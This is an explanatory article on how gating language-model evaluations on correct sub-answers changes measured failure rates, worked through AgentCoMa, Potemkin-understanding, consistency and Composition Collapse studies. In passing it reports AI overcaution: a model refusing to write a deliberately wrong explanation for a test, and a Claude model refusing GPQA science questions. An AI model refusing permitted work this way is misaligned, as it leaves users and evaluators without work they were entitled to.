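# Gating evaluations on sub-question correctness: how conditioning on passed prerequisites changes measured failure rates

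## Failure rates counted only on questions whose parts were answered correctly

Many tests of language models contain questions whose answer depends on several smaller answers. To work out which came first, the telephone or powered flight, a model needs the dates of the telephone (1876) and the Wright brothers' flight (1903), and then has to compare them. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Composition Collapse* to point out that a wrong answer has two possible explanations. Either the model does not reliably have one of the dates, or it has both and still fails to compare them. More factual training might supply a missing date, but it would do little for a model that has both dates and cannot put them in order.

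On plain accuracy, a model that knows two dates but fails to say which came first scores the same on that question as a model that never learned either date. One way to tell them apart is to ask for each date separately. In one failure that Yu and colleagues present, a model had given the right dates for the discovery of penicillin and the end of the First World War. When asked which came first, it replied only that it had insufficient evidence, an answer the instructions allowed when a model was uncertain.

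Some evaluations count a model's failure on a question only if the model answered all the question's parts correctly. A *compound question* is one whose answer depends on several smaller answers, and a *sub-question* tests one of those prerequisites on its own. The *gate* is the rule that decides whether a model has passed a compound question's prerequisites. With the simplest gate, the evaluator asks each sub-question once and requires every answer to be right. A model's *gate-passing set* is the set of compound questions whose prerequisites it passed, and its *gate pass rate* is that set's share of all the compound questions. Two models given the same test will usually have different gate-passing sets, because they answer different sub-questions correctly.

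The table below sorts 100 invented compound questions by how one imaginary model did on them.

| | Whole right | Whole wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| At least one part wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The *ungated failure rate* is the share of all compound questions answered wrongly, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. The *conditional failure rate* is the share of the gate-passing set answered wrongly, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. Yu and colleagues call it residual failure and write it as R = |E| / |G|, where G is the gate-passing set and E is the part of G with a wrong final answer. This calculation excludes the whole bottom row, both the 5 successes and the 35 failures. The 25% is an upper limit on the rate of failures to combine the parts, since the 15 wrong answers can include badly formatted ones. The 60 questions also may not be as hard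 as the other 40.

The same quantity is sometimes reported as a success rate. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) measures the fraction of two-step answers that are right among the cases where the model answered both one-step questions correctly. (In the invented table, that would be 75%.) Its questions look like "What is the birthday of X's friend?" The friend is always one of 100,000 individuals, so a lucky guess is improbable. The success rate stayed very low in most of the paper's experimental settings, even though the model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

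For the 5 questions in the bottom left cell, the model got the whole right without getting all of the parts right. This can easily happen, because a model that wrongly dates the telephone to 1886 can still put the two events in the right order, and a guess between two events is right half the time. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, found that the cell can be large even without a two-way choice. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B-Instruct two documents and a question that needed both, after discarding every question that their models could answer without the full set of documents. When the question and both documents were in English, 7% of the correct final answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question and a right answer to the second. For Chinese questions with at least one document in another language, the figure was 33%. One common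 way of reporting results subtracts the count in this cell without showing it.

### Two meanings of "compositionality gap"

Papers in this area often report a "compositionality gap", a term from Ofir Press and co-authors, who tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Later papers cite them for the term but define it in two ways that give different numbers.

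One meaning is a drop in accuracy. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the share of items on which a model gets every step right when the steps are asked separately, and subtract the share of compound questions it gets right. In the invented table, the gap is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points.

The other meaning is a conditional failure rate: the share of examples on which a model gets the whole chain wrong, among those on which it solves every step. That is 15 out of 60, or 25%. It does not measure a drop in accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) plotted this rate in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, which tested models on chains such as book to author to author's birth year. The definition in the main text doesn't restrict the denominator to examples with every step solved, so it could be read as 15 out of 100, and the figure caption is the safer guide.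 On four tasks with 100 examples each, the rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, and 41% and 31% for the corresponding DeepSeek pair, V3 and R1.

Yu and colleagues nearly use both meanings of "compositionality gap" in one paper. Their introduction describes it as the drop from single-step to multi-step accuracy. This drop starts from a higher accuracy than the one in *AgentCoMa*, because a model gets any one part right at least as often as it gets all of them right. Their appendix credits Press and co-authors with the sub-question gate, on which the conditional rate is based.

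Let the four cells of the table be a (parts right, whole right), b (parts right, whole wrong), c (a part wrong, whole right) and d (a part wrong, whole wrong), each as a share of all questions. The drop in accuracy is (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c, and the conditional failure rate is b / (a + b). The drop therefore subtracts successes on questions where the model got a part wrong from failures on questions where it got every part right. It can be zero even when b is large, and unlike a failure rate, it can be negative. Dividing the drop by the gate pass rate, a + b, gives the conditional failure rate only when c is zero.

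Meng and colleagues divide the same cell b by all the wrong answers, b / (b + d), and report values up to 18% for this "compositional failure ratio". In the invented table, the ratio is 15 out of 50, or 30%. It measures the share of a model's wrong answers that occur despite correct parts, but it depends heavily on how often the parts themselves fail.

### What AgentCoMa's totals leave open

AgentCoMa illustrates well how much the choice matters, because its items are simple and it reports a lot of detail. Each compound question requires a commonsense decision followed by a single arithmetic operation. In one item, the reader has 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and must work out how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones are stored there. The answer is five. The commonsense sub-question is which of the tools go into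 the cabinet. In the arithmetic sub-question, the drill, the cords and the leaf blower are already identified as the things to store, and the reader only has to count them.

The test set has 180 such items. Alazraki and colleagues ran 61 open-weight models on it, asking for step-by-step reasoning each time, and analyzed 16 of them, with 3 to 141 billion parameters, more closely. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. On average, the 16 models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases and the compound question in 51%, a gap of 29 points. Across all 61 models, the medians were nearly 75% and 42%.

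The totals alone do not determine the conditional failure rate, because they do not show which questions overlap. The rate is not 29%, the difference between 80% and 51%. Suppose a single model has exactly these totals on 100 questions. It passes both steps on 80 questions and fails a step on 20. It gets 51 compound questions right and 49 wrong. The conditional failure rate depends on how many of the 49 wrong answers are among the 80 questions where it passed both steps.

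The failure rate on the 80 questions with no failed step is lowest if the model answered all 20 of the other questions wrong. That leaves 29 of the 49 wrong answers among the 80, for a rate of 29/80, or 36%. The rate is highest if all 49 wrong answers are among the 80, which gives 49/80, or 61%. The model would then have answered all 20 of the other compound questions correctly despite failing a step in each, which is far-fetched but consistent with the totals.

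| Questions out of 100 | Lowest possible | Highest possible | If 74% of failures have both steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right, whole right | 51 | 31 | 44 |
| Both steps right, whole wrong | 29 | 49 | 36 |
| A step wrong, whole right | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| A step wrong, whole wrong | 20 | 0 | 13 |
| Drop in accuracy | 29 points | 29 points | 29 points |
| Conditional failure rate | 36% | 61% | 45% |

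If P is the gate pass rate and F is the ungated failure rate, the share of questions that both pass the gate and count as failures is at least P + F − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P and F. Dividing both limits by P gives the range for the conditional failure rate.

The last column of the table uses information missing from the totals. Alazraki and colleagues also checked whether the model that failed a compound question had passed its steps, and found that it had passed both in 74% of failures. Since 74% of 49 is about 36, the conditional rate is near 45%. This is an estimate because the 74% is an average over 16 models with different totals, but it is probably close. Reporting this share for each model would remove the ambiguity. Their public leaderboard gives each model's share of questions with all steps correct, its accuracy on the compound questions and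 the difference between the two, so a reader can work out only the range in which the conditional rate falls.

Sometimes the ranges alone show that two models with similar gaps have different conditional failure rates. Two of the 16 models, Art 3B and Mixtral 141B, have gaps of 23.9 and 24.5 points. Art passed both steps on 57.8% of the items and got 33.9% of the compound questions right, so its conditional failure rate is at least 41%. Mixtral passed both steps on 90.6% and got 66.1% right, so its rate is between 27% and 37%. Whatever the overlaps are, Art failed a larger share of the questions whose parts it had passed, because its gap comes out of a much smaller gate-passing set.

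Dividing by all failures can mislead in the opposite direction, by making larger models look worse at combining steps. Larger models fail the compound questions less often even when they get both steps right. Their conditional failure rate is about 36%, compared with about 59% for models with up to 8 billion parameters. These rates are calculated from each group's average totals and the share of its failures that came with both steps right. That share is 83% for the larger models and 58% for the smaller ones, because larger models miss fewer individual steps.

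Alazraki and colleagues ran the same 16 models on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions from Press and co-authors. The models got both parts right in 53% of cases and the compound question right in 52%, a gap that Alazraki and colleagues call negligible. The gap is negligible as a drop in accuracy, but the failure rate on questions with both parts right could be as high as about 18%. More than 80% of the compound failures involved a wrong part, so up to 9 or 10 of every 100 questions could be failures with both parts right. The gap is small because the models also got nearly as many compound questions right despite getting a part wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B, these successes outnumbered the failures: it got both parts right on 67.2% of the questions and the compound question right on 71.2%. The contrast that Alazraki and colleagues draw between the two benchmarks still holds when measured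 by conditional failure rate, at 45% against at most about 18%.

### The human comparison

A large drop could also mean that the compound questions are confusingly written. To check this, Alazraki and colleagues recruited 45 crowdworkers on Prolific, requiring only fluent English and a high-school education. Each worker answered 12 questions, in their head or on paper, without a calculator or web search. That makes 540 answers, just enough to cover the three questions in each of the 180 items once.

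People answered 84.4% of the commonsense steps and 89.4% of the arithmetic steps correctly. They got both steps right on 78.9% of the items and answered 82.8% of the compound questions correctly. Ten of the 16 models got both steps right more often than people did, but the highest model score on the compound questions was 73.3%. These results are fairly good evidence that the questions are sound and that combining the steps adds little difficulty for people.

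The human data do not provide a conditional failure rate, however, because the compound question and the two sub-questions of each item always went to different people. No one's failures can therefore be counted only on items whose parts that person answered correctly. The 78.9% is the share of items on which two different people each answered their own sub-question correctly, which the authors suggest may be why it is slightly lower than the score on the compound questions. Separating the questions made sense, because someone who has just worked out which tools are electrical would find it easier to count them. A model that receives each question in a fresh prompt carries nothing over, so the same model can answer all three.

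## How benchmarks use prerequisite checks

Evaluators can use prerequisite checks in four ways. They can drop questions with a failed prerequisite, as the conditional failure rate does, or keep those questions and score them zero. They can also run the checks beforehand to choose which questions go into the benchmark. Finally, they can score every question as usual and use the checks only to sort wrong answers into types.

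The hypothetical model from earlier passed every sub-question for 60 of 100 questions. It answered the full question correctly in 45 of those 60 cases and in 5 of the other 40.

| What the evaluator does with the gate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | (45 + 5) / 100 | 50% right |
| Drops questions with a failed part | 45 / 60 | 75% right |
| Scores questions with a failed part zero | 45 / 100 | 45% right |
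| Builds the benchmark from the 60 passed questions | 45 / 60 for this model | 75% right, and other models get the same 60 |
| Sorts the wrong answers | 15 and 35 out of 50 | 50% right, with every part right in 30% of the errors |

Dropping items that fail the gate gives a success rate of a / (a + b), and scoring them as zero gives a / (a + b + c + d). The second rate is therefore the gate pass rate times the success rate among items that pass, here 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

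The two scores can respond differently when a model misses more of the parts. If the model passes all the parts of only 40 questions and gets 30 of those questions right, dropping still gives 75%, while zero-scoring falls to 30%. Dropping can even raise the score of a model that gets worse. If the original model instead began to miss a part in each of the 15 questions where it now passes every part but fails the whole, those questions would leave the denominator and its score would rise to 100%. Zero-scoring would leave it at 45%.

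Zero-scoring, which the benchmark KWBench uses, makes sense when an answer reached without the prerequisites deserves no credit. But the remaining 55% includes the 15 failures with every part right, the 35 with a part wrong and the 5 successes that the rule scores as zero, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails to combine correct parts.

When the gate chooses the questions, the evaluator usually runs it on one anchor model, and every later model answers the questions whose prerequisites the anchor passed. Later models may lack those prerequisites. Sorting the failures, as OracleLadder does, leaves the set of questions unchanged, and the results can be reported alongside any of the other scores.

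An all-or-nothing score often needs to be broken down by stage. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models a staged test, with five trials each, and a trial passed only if it cleared every stage. None of the 15 trials passed. Eight failed at the first stage, and the rest failed by the third. In four of those eight, the first condition the model missed was that a single rate of decay had to hold across four very different domains. A model could describe the decay in each domain separately and still miss that condition. The zero pass rate also hides that no model ever predicted a change in the wrong direction, although 23 of 60 predictions had the right direction but the wrong ratio.

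### A definition as the gate

In the two-step questions described so far, each sub-question supplies a piece of the final answer. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) used a looser prerequisite in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They counted a model's attempts to use a concept only if it had first defined the concept correctly. They call a failure after a correct definition a "potemkin", after the villages that were only façades. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out" with a third line ending in "soft". When asked, it seemed to recognize that the two words do not rhyme.

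The gate is based on an argument about exams. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of examples S such that no other interpretation in F_h agrees with f* on all of S. A model whose interpretation lies outside F_h can pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong.

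The study tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier: Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the study counted how often the model then failed at three tasks: saying whether an example was an instance of the concept, generating an instance under given constraints, and editing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

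| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs between the columns because of a correction for chance. A model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its error rate is (1 − k) / 2, and doubling that gives 1 − k, the share it did not know. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors for this reason and left the other two tasks alone. The correction is reasonable for comparing a yes-or-no task with an open one, but it makes classification look like the task with the most wrong answers when it had the fewest. (In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give 0.44 as the overall classification rate. The seven models' rates in the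 same table average 0.55.)

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. It then halves all three columns, but the generation and editing columns should not be halved. Gemini-2.0, for example, has a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, which is only possible if every answer was wrong.

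The gate excludes only about 13 of the 224 pairs of a model and a concept, because 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each pair had one generation task, so a 40% failure rate on the remaining 211 is about 84 failures. Without the gate, the failure rate would be between 38% and 43%, depending on how many of the 13 excluded pairs also failed. The gate therefore barely changes the failure rate, but it establishes that nearly all of these failures came from models that could state the definition.

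It is less clear that the failures show an inability to apply the definition. Averaged over the seven models, the generation rate was about 0.71 in game theory, 0.40 for literary techniques and 0.16 for psychological biases. The game theory tasks had demanding constraints, and one required a three-by-three payoff matrix with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can gain without another losing). A person who understands Pareto optimality could fail that task, and a correct definition is no evidence that a model can build such a matrix. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

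Mancoridis and colleagues recognize that one definition is a fairly weak test, so they simulated a stricter gate that required the definition and a number of correct classifications of the same concept. They then tested the models on ten more classification questions, leaving out models that did no better than chance. Making the gate longer brought "only modest performance gains". If a model's errors were concentrated in a few misunderstood concepts, a few extra questions should have screened those concepts out, and results on the rest should have improved a lot. The small gain suggests that the errors were scattered across concepts, including ones the model usually handled correctly.

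The LessWrong post makes the stronger objection that a correct definition may not be a keystone for humans either, since students often memorize definitions and standard problems without being able to use them. The study has no human baseline that could settle this. To address the worry that the tasks were too hard, it offers selected examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would supposedly not make, which is much weaker evidence than AgentCoMa's test of its questions on 45 crowdworkers. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalize badly, which seems fair for the models of that time.

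Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated version, in which follow-up questions were generated only after a model passed the gate. Nine models answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. For each conceptual question a model got right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded the answers in a separate prompt. It also graded answers into which it had deliberately put an error. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. Because each model wrote its own questions, this figure measures how consistent the models are with themselves, and their rates do not come from a common test.

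### Several checks in a row

When a benchmark applies several checks in sequence, each check applies only to the questions that passed the earlier ones, so its exclusion rate is a share of those remaining questions. If the rates are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the share of questions that pass all three checks is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃), and adding the rates overstates the share excluded.

The order of the checks affects each check's reported exclusion rate but not which questions pass them all, as long as the checks themselves stay the same. Suppose check A would exclude 20 questions out of 100, check B would exclude 30, and 10 questions would fail both. Sixty questions pass both checks in either order. If A goes first, the exclusion rates are 20% for A and 25% for B (20 of the remaining 80). If B goes first, they are 30% for B and 14% for A (10 of the remaining 70). A low rate for a late check may only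 mean that an earlier check excluded the same questions.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) used a chain like this in a follow-up to the automated procedure. The follow-up covered ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In each of 12 tests, a model produces something that is supposed to have a certain property, and a second prompt to the same model tests whether it treats the result as having that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above", and then has to answer its own question.

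The first check is whether the model can name a single concept behind the original question. A question about which tribe Crazy Horse led failed this check because it tests a fact rather than a general concept. If the question is multiple-choice, the model must also have answered it correctly. Mistral Large failed this second check on a puzzle about a chain of people accusing each other of lying. The "none of the above" test also requires that the added option make sense. It would not in a puzzle about which of three books is leftmost, because the options already list all three.

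| Check | Excluded, out of the cases that reached it | Left from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No concept identified | 15.25% | 84.8 |
| Original question answered wrongly | 13.00% | 73.7 |
| "None of the above" infeasible | 25.17% | 55.2 |

About 55% of cases remain if the checks apply in turn, but this figure applies only to the "none of the above" test on multiple-choice questions. Tests that ask for examples or properties of a concept skip the third check, so about 74% would remain. The 55% is an estimate, because the published rates pool all models and source benchmarks, and Mancoridis and Hitzig note that several checks can apply to the same case. If the first two rates were both shares of the full set, between 54% and 63% would remain, depending on how much they overlap.

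Of the three checks, only the second, on the original question, gates on correctness. The first mainly removes unsuitable types of questions, and the third, which removes the most, concerns the answer options. The loss of 45 cases in 100 therefore does not show that the models lacked 45% of the prerequisites.

A fourth check excludes refusals in tests where the model has to write an explanation, sometimes a deliberately bad one. For example, the study excluded a case in which GPT-5.2 refused to give a wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. Refusals accounted for 7.63% of the cases that reached this check. About 68% of multiple-choice cases remain after this check and the first two.

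Whether refusals are excluded or scored zero can matter a great deal. DeepLearning.AI reported an extreme example from ordinary benchmarking in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56%. On the tester's overall index, the same change lowered its score by only about 0.2 points.

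Mancoridis and Hitzig drew one fixed set of questions for all the models before running anything, and they did not replace questions that a model's checks excluded. Each model therefore starts with the same questions and ends with its own subset, and the exclusions stay on record. If they had kept drawing new questions until every model had a full set, the models would have had the same number of questions, but the sets would have differed even more between models.

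They write that the rates are "best read as consistency conditional on scoring eligibility". The gates can systematically remove harder or differently structured items, and different ones for each model, so the remaining concepts do not represent the original benchmarks. This caveat applies to all of the study's agreement scores, which vary widely by test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 when judging whether their own examples of a concept were valid, but −0.08 when they had to recognize that an explanation they had deliberately left incomplete was incomplete.

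The caveat also applies to the finding that gave the paper its title. Models that answered more consistently also repeated more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in a separate dataset. This association holds between models, but a single model's consistency on a concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. The regression controls for accuracy on medical exam questions but not for which cases the gates removed for each model. It would be good to repeat the comparison on cases that every model passed.

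### Models with known training data

An evaluator can check whether a commercial model knows two facts but usually cannot find out what text it learned them from. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. All 100,000 people appear in the training text in single facts, but only half also appear in two-step statements, such as where someone's friend was born. The paper tests nine ways of adding further text about that half. The models must answer without writing out any reasoning.

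When both single facts were answered correctly, the success rate on two-step questions was between 44% and 60% with six of the nine kinds of added text, for people in the first half whose two-step questions were not used in fine-tuning. It was 0% with the other three kinds. One of these added only single facts, and the other two always named the friend in the middle. For people in the other half, who never appeared in two-step statements, the rate was 0% with all nine kinds.

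In that last result, the gate rules out missing knowledge as the explanation for the failures. With some kinds of added text, the models' accuracy on single facts about the second half fell to between 37% and 48%, apparently because the additions crowded out the plain biographies. Missing knowledge could therefore have explained most of the failures on two-step questions, but the success rate is still zero when only cases with both facts correct are counted. The models are tiny by current standards (the main one has 124 million parameters) and had to answer in one pass, so the result is weak evidence about large models that can work through the steps in writing.

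The success rates for the first half are harder to interpret because the training text can state two-step facts about these people directly. A model may remember where someone's friend was born without working out who the friend is, and gating on the two single facts does not rule this out.

With the most successful kind of added text, the model got 76% of all two-step questions right, but only 60% of those for which it answered both single-fact questions correctly. If both figures describe the same answers, the model did better on two-step questions when it had missed at least one of the single facts than when it had gotten both right. The same pattern appears with the other five kinds of text that worked, and the paper does not explain it. Direct recall could explain why missing a single fact does little harm, but not why it would help. Perhaps the two figures come from different runs or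 different scoring. The zero for the second half holds whatever the explanation, since those models got almost no two-step questions right with or without the gate.

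## Deciding when a prerequisite counts as passed

A gate needs a rule for how reliably a model must answer a sub-question before the prerequisite counts as passed. The simplest rule requires only one correct answer. Yu and colleagues require a correct answer to every paraphrase of the question. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the model eight tries at each sub-question and accepts a single success. Its evaluation, OracleLadder, uses math problems that a stronger model has broken into steps.

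Some rules let through more lucky answers than others. Suppose a model reliably knows 70% of the facts in a test and gets each of the others right half the time, and every compound question needs two facts. If the evaluator asks about each fact once, the model passes 85% of the facts, 70% through knowledge and 15% through luck. It passes both facts in 0.85², or 72%, of the questions, but reliably knows both in only 0.7², or 49%. In about 32% of the passing questions (23 of every 72), the model therefore got at least one fact right by luck.

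Suppose a model always answers correctly about a share s of facts, the stable ones, and answers correctly about an unstable fact with probability p. A fact passes if the model correctly answers all m probes, which are separate questions about that fact. If the probes are independent, a fact passes with probability s + (1 − s)pᵐ. When a compound question includes k facts, the share of passing questions that rest on at least one unstable fact is 1 − [s / (s + (1 − s)pᵐ)]ᵏ.

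| Rule for each fact | Unstable facts that pass | Two-fact questions that pass | Of these, share resting on an unstable fact | Failure rate of a perfect combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, right | 50% | 72% | 32% | 17% |
| Two probes, both right | 25% | 60% | 18% | 9% |
| Four probes, all right | 6% | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Eight tries, at least one right | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51% | 28% |

The last column is for a model that always correctly combines the facts it recalls correctly. It gets one try at the compound question, and any wrong fact makes its answer wrong. After a one-probe gate, this model would still have a conditional failure rate of 17%, because it gets a fact wrong half the time after guessing it correctly at the gate. The problem grows with the number of facts. Among questions that need four facts, 54% of those that pass a one-probe gate rest on an unstable fact, compared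 with 10% of those that pass a four-probe gate.

The rule of one success in eight filters out almost nothing in this example. But OracleLadder also gives the model eight tries at the compound question, which makes the rule much more reasonable. The perfect combiner then needs to get both facts right together only once, so it would fail about 1% of the time instead of 28%.

The rule is more harmful when success on the parts is rare. If a model solves each of two parts in one try out of eight, it gets both right in the same try once in 64. It would miss the whole problem in all eight tries about 88% of the time, even if it combined the parts perfectly. Success rates this low are common on hard questions. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 research-level math questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 questions in only one to three of its 20 tries at each. A sub-question that a model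 solves 3 times in 20 has a 73% chance of passing a gate that requires one success in eight tries.

A strict rule also leads to errors, because a model can slip on a fact it knows and a grader can reject a right answer. If a model fails any one probe of a known fact 5% of the time, it passes all four independent probes of that fact 81% of the time, and passes all the probes for two such facts 66% of the time. The strict rule then excludes about a third of the two-fact questions whose facts the model knows.

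### Why four paraphrases are worth fewer than four probes

The 5% in the table applies when a model's answers to the four paraphrases of an unstable fact are independent. If a model that gets one paraphrase right always gets the other three right, four paraphrases are no better than one probe, and the share is 32%. If the four answers are always all right or all wrong for half the unstable facts, and independent for the other half, the share is about 20%, slightly worse than with two independent probes.

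The four answers are probably not fully independent. All the paraphrases name the same event, so a cue in the name that suggests the right century will help with every one. Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, so the answers vary only with the wording. The paraphrases also share one prompt template and one grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a quirk of either can affect all four answers in the same way.

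The prompt template seems to matter a lot. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 122 compound questions that had passed the gate, each in three prompt formats, and only 24 got the same final answer in all three. The model declined to answer 3% of the time with the standard prompt, 25% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning, and 46% with plain text. Because these were compound questions, the result is only indirect evidence about single facts. Still, a fact that is stable across four wordings in one template may not be stable in another.

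The grader can also pass answers that are too weak to serve as prerequisites. One author checked 225 of its decisions and found that it had accepted "early 17th century" for 1608, and had sometimes accepted a statement that the evidence was insufficient as an answer to a question about a single fact. More often, it rejected correct answers, accepting only 56% of those the author judged right. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual error rates are probably much lower.

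### A double gate on historical dates

The benchmark in *Composition Collapse* uses 79 dated historical facts, each with four paraphrases. Yu and colleagues generated 390 compound questions from these facts. Thirty ask which of two events, more than 50 years apart, came first. The other 360 each use 4 to 11 facts and ask the model to rank events by date, pick out those that followed a reference event, or find one that fell within an interval. The model must answer from memory, with one to four sentences of reasoning.

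A compound question passes the double gate if the model correctly answers every paraphrase of each fact and every sub-question in the wording that matches the compound question. The study tested open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

The gate seems to have measured whether models could produce a fact in the test format as well as whether they knew it. Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, passed it on fewer than five questions of any length. Yu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, but Llama-3-8B's score of 0.0% looks more like a failure to answer in the required format, since it is hard to believe that the model knew none of these famous dates. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 5.1%, but after reinforcement learning on 210 compound questions, it passed the gate on 34 four-fact questions.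 That training rewarded right answers without showing them, so it can hardly have taught the model the dates.

The main result concerns three models with nearly equal scores for factual stability.

| Model | Main kind of later training | Stability score | Failure on gate-passing two-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 87.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Learning from human preferences | 89.9% | 12% |
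| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitating written reasoning | 88.0% | 47% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models with the same knowledge can differ by 47 points in their ability to combine it, even on the benchmark's easiest questions. DeepHermes did about as well as chance when choosing between two events. But these rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model.

The three models probably also differed in how stable their knowledge of the facts was. One table describes the scores as shares of probes answered correctly, but an appendix treats such a score as a share of facts. The table's description fits the scores, because 277 and 278 out of 316 probes give 87.7% and 88.0%, and no whole number out of 79 facts gives either. Qwen3's 39 wrong answers could be spread over 39 facts or concentrated in 10, so it could have answered all four paraphrases correctly for anywhere from 40 to 69 of the 79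 facts. In table order, the models passed the gate on 17, 25 and 19 of the 30 two-fact questions, which suggests their knowledge was less evenly matched than the scores imply.

On the longer, six-fact questions, every model that passed the gate often enough to measure failed at least 67% of the time. The kind of question mattered as much as its length. On four-fact questions, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the questions about what followed a reference event and 92.9% of the ranking questions. The higher failure rate on rankings is not surprising, since four events can be ranked in 24 ways and one misplaced event makes the answer wrong.

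Much of the difficulty came from the limit on reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3 think at length before answering, its failure rate fell from 56.8% to 28.6% on four-fact questions and from 92.3% to 23.1% on eight-fact questions. (Elsewhere they give the eight-fact rate without thinking as 100%.) Qwen3's stability score also fell, to 82.3%, when it was allowed to think, so the gate-passing sets differed slightly. Even so, the high failure rates are weak evidence about models that reason at length by default, as most leading models now do.

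### The reinforcement-learning comparison

The three models in the main comparison differ in much more than their later training. To isolate the effect of training, Yu and colleagues trained copies of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in different ways on compound questions. Some copies learned to imitate the correct answer, with or without written reasoning. Others learned by reinforcement, trying each question eight times and receiving a reward for correct final answers, plus small adjustments for format.

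| Training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Imitating answers, 2 and 4 facts | 19.0% | 63.8% | – | – |
| Imitating reasoning and answers, 2 and 4 facts | 23.5% | 76.9% | – | – |
| Reinforcement, 2 and 4 facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Reinforcement, 2, 4 and 6 facts | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| Same, with heavier training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
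| Heavier training, 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The table gives conditional failure rates, and the columns for 4, 6 and 8 facts also include questions with 7, 9 and 11. Reinforcement learning cut failure on four-fact questions by at least 45 points, while the stability scores moved by only a few points, so better recall of single facts cannot explain most of the gain. Training the model to imitate written reasoning made it worse than no training. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over only weakly to longer questions, and failure on eight-fact questions stayed above 70% until the training included questions of that length.

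A serious concern is that the training and test questions may have overlapped. The three training sets have 120, 210 and 300 questions. The benchmark has exactly 120 questions with 2 or 4 facts, 210 when those with 6 facts are included, and 300 when those with 8 facts are included as well. Yu and colleagues describe the untrained lengths as held out but do not say that the test questions at the trained lengths were new. If the model was trained on those same questions, it may partly have learned their answers, which would also explain why the gains were so much larger at the trained lengths.

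Learned answers probably don't explain all of the improvement. The failure rate on six-fact questions fell by 19 points in the copy trained only on shorter questions, while the copy trained to imitate the correct answers directly hardly improved. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning helped the model combine facts, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In a replication by Yu and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct failed 17.9% of four-fact questions after training. They give no rate from before training, so the figure does not show how much the model improved.

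### What the paraphrase check changes

Yu and colleagues also calculated failure rates with only the sub-question check, the usual single gate. The overall rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. Adding the paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the single gate, according to the main text, or 14% to 48%, according to the appendix.

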